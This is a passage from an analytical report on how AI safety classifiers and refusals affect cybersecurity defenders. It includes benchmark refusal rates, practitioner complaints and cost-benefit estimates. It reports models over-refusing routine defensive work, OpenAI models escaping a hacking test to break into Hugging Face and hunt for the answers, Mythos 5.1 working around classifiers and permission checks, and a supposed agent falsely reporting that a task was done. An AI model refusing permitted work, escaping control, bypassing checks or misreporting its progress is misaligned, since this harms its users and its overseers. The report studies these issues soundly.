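| Ambiguous | Refusals | 75.3% | 57.8% |
| Ambiguous | Helpful answers | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| All three types | Step-by-step discussion of the task | 74.2% | 57.2% |
| Benign only | Step-by-step discussion of the task | 99.5% | 90.0% |

An earlier refusal made models less likely to help with an ambiguous question, so one mistaken refusal could affect the rest of a defender's conversation. Earlier refusals hardly affected benign questions, which still got full help in 397 of 400 cases. Earlier helpful answers made models more likely to help with an ambiguous question, but this effect was smaller and did not recur when the researchers repeated part of the experiment.

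The step-by-step result partly eases the concern about decomposed misuse. Full help fell by 37% for high-risk questions and 31% for ambiguous ones, but benign users also lost some help, with a 10% fall. The models therefore became more cautious mainly where caution was more useful. The effect varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave full help with 67 of 75 questions when asked directly and 20 after the discussion, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 44 to 59. The comparison is imperfect because the discussion ended with a request for another version of a demonstration, not the original question.

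Some models may refuse too little when they act as agents. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) found that six of eight leading models never refused to identify vulnerabilities in real systems. As a remedy, it proposes that agents check the systems they are working on instead of relying on what the user says about them.

The competition's refusal rates therefore probably overstate how often current models refuse ordinary defensive questions. Neither newer study tested current models on the students' requests, so the improvement is hard to measure exactly. The finding about permission may even have reversed for some models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the underlying model rarely refuses benign requests on sensitive topics, and accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus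 5 does.

Many of the remaining false refusals come from separate classifiers. 3R-Bench did not include the Fable models, which have Anthropic's strictest classifiers. In September, Anthropic began letting all Fable users search source code for vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and vulnerability searches of compiled programs still go to an Opus model. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer security interventions per session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Some of that drop comes from allowing a new kind of work, not from telling attackers and defenders apart more accurately.

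Pogorelec reported a further reduction of about 60% with Fable 5.2 in November. If both reductions applied to the same work, a team that met 100 blocks with Fable 5 would meet about 16 with Fable 5.2. The starting rate for security teams is unknown, however, because Anthropic's launch figure covered all users.

Anthropic classified malware analysis as benign in July, but its autumn help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, warns that classifiers may still interrupt this work for users without verified access.

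### What practitioners report

Security workers' published accounts are anecdotes. They show what can go wrong but not how often, because people rarely write about requests that worked.

The most detailed account comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, it discovered that an AI system had broken into its network. OpenAI later said its own models were responsible. The models had escaped onto the internet during a test of their hacking abilities and, according to OpenAI, went looking for the test's answers.

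Hugging Face wanted to use a model to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which required submitting real attack commands and exploit code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards on commercial models blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the models were Claude Opus and Fable. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own computers. With AI, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

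Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* reports that the blocks delayed the response, but Hugging Face did not say by how much. The switch also had the advantage of keeping the stolen credentials in the logs within the company's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that defenders in a live incident can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, notes that Delangue's business depends on open models. But Hugging Face wrote in its own disclosure that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

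Other complaints concern routine work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) reports that safeguards blocked a question in April about the settings of Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to code. Helton applied to Anthropic's verification programme and got approval a few days later. The model then wrote ransomware, which the approval had specifically excluded. Strict safeguards can therefore block harmless questions and still miss prohibited requests.

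Vaughan (2026) counted at least ten substantial public complaints about false alarms in OpenAI's programming tool Codex between April and July. The complaints involved ordinary software development, system administration and authorised defensive work, and one user called the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defending networks. Ten complaints reveal little about the overall rate, because most people who hit a block probably don't file a public report. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that its systems may flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and says the company wants very few users to need trusted access.

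An AI developer can also lose customers this way. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### Minutes, weaker models and unfinished work

When an AI model refuses a defender's request, the defender usually loses a few minutes rewriting the question, looking up the answer or doing the work by hand. During an attack, those minutes may let an intruder reach another machine. On an ordinary day, the number of refusals matters more than the length of each delay. An analyst who loses ten minutes five times a day loses more than four hours in a five-day week.

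Switching models can reduce the delay, but only if the replacement is good enough and the company allows it. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the Hugging Face break-in, recommends in an article for SANS that companies test an open-weight model before they need one. He warns against treating an exception process as a fallback. An application for verified access that takes two days cannot help during an intrusion. Large companies can prepare a spare model more easily than a small hospital with one IT administrator.

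Refusals may do the most harm when they leave a flaw unpatched. If a model refuses to help test a repair and the maintainer postpones it, attackers have longer to find the flaw. If a weaker model takes over a code review after a refusal and misses a serious flaw, the maintainer may wrongly conclude that the code is safe.

None of these studies measured such outcomes. Campbell and colleagues describe a comparison of each team's refusal rate with its competition score but report no result. It could have shown whether teams that met more refusals scored lower, though such a link might only mean that weaker teams asked questions that models were more likely to refuse.

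Campbell and colleagues argue that an automated agent responding to an intrusion may be unable to rephrase a refused request or ask a person for help. It might then stop without warning, or report that it had finished while the system remained exposed. They did not test agents, but longer tasks give safeguards more chances to block a request. If an agent makes 20 sensitive requests and each has an independent 2% chance of being blocked, there is a 33% chance that at least one will be.

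When safeguards interrupt a task, the result depends on how the developer built the system. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 4.8 took over most of the security tasks that the safeguards interrupted. On one test of computer use, however, Anthropic gave Fable a score of zero whenever the safeguards intervened. A company that uses agents for defence needs to know whether another model will take over, and to have the agent alert a person when it can't continue.

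Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to complete a user's task. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. A mistaken block might therefore occasionally lead an agent to exceed its authority, which would create a new security problem.

### Whether attackers pay the same price

Attackers can ignore a company's rules about approved software, try several services and run open-weight models without safeguards. Employers, contracts and privacy obligations often limit which models defenders can use. Defenders also have less control over timing, because they may have to respond immediately, while an attacker can wait a day for a better tool.

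The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence for this asymmetry than it appears. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' refusals for the test, so the break-in does not show that an ordinary criminal could get the same help from a hosted model. The defenders also found an alternative in GLM-5.2, which analysed logs well enough. Forlini reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, used the case to argue that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty. That argument makes sense for analysing logs, but it doesn't justify letting Fable write exploits that GLM-5.2 can't.

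Refusals slow attackers down somewhat, as they did participants in RAND's trial, and an attacker who keeps trying risks losing their account. A defender who is blocked can verify their identity, which most attackers would rather avoid.

Whether a refusal hinders attackers more than defenders depends on the request. Refusing to explain a well-known weakness hardly delays an attacker but may delay a defender at a critical moment. Refusing to write an exploit that only the best models can produce hinders an attacker much more, but it can also seriously hinder a legitimate penetration tester who lacks verified access.

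### When false refusals are worth the cost

Matt Suiche, who works at the AI security start-up Tolmo, defended Fable 5's strict launch in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). He said it was better to catch too many people than too few at first, and relax the safeguards later. Anthropic defends its safety margin in much the same way. Stopping an attack on a hospital could justify wasting a few minutes of thousands of defenders' time.

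Suppose a classifier causes 40,000 false refusals a month, and each takes 15 minutes of a defender's time, valued at $100 an hour. The total cost is $1 million. It also blocks 1,000 attackers, of whom 900 get the same help elsewhere. If one in ten of the other 100 would have carried out a successful attack causing $500,000 of damage, the classifier prevents ten attacks and saves $5 million, so it is worthwhile.

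But if one in 4,000 false refusals leads to an unpatched flaw and a $500,000 break-in, there are ten such break-ins. The cost to defenders rises to $6 million, and the classifier does more harm than good. All these figures are invented, but they show that a few serious outcomes can decide the comparison, so counting wasted minutes is not enough.

A developer could measure how refusals affect defenders by randomly giving verified security teams either its usual safeguards or more permissive ones. It could then compare how long tasks took, how many the teams abandoned and how many known flaws remained unpatched after 30 days. Campbell and colleagues also recommend measuring the effect on later work, not just the refusal rate. Researchers could use Linder and colleagues' ratings to give more weight to refusals of common, essential defensive tasks.

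Measuring prevented attacks is harder, since a developer can't ethically loosen its safeguards for real criminals to see what happens. It could instead hire testers to attack a simulated network, using its model with either the usual safeguards or looser ones. All testers would also have search engines and open-weight models. If 30 of 100 testers succeeded with the looser safeguards and 25 of 100 with the usual ones, the usual safeguards would have prevented five simulated attacks. Counting blocked requests would overstate the benefit, because some blocked testers would still have succeeded.

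The developer would then need to estimate how many real attackers resemble the testers and how much damage they would do. Those estimates would be uncertain, but the comparison could still show which refusals are hardest to justify. If a stricter setting made defenders slower to repair flaws but left the testers' success rate unchanged, the developer would have good reason to loosen it.
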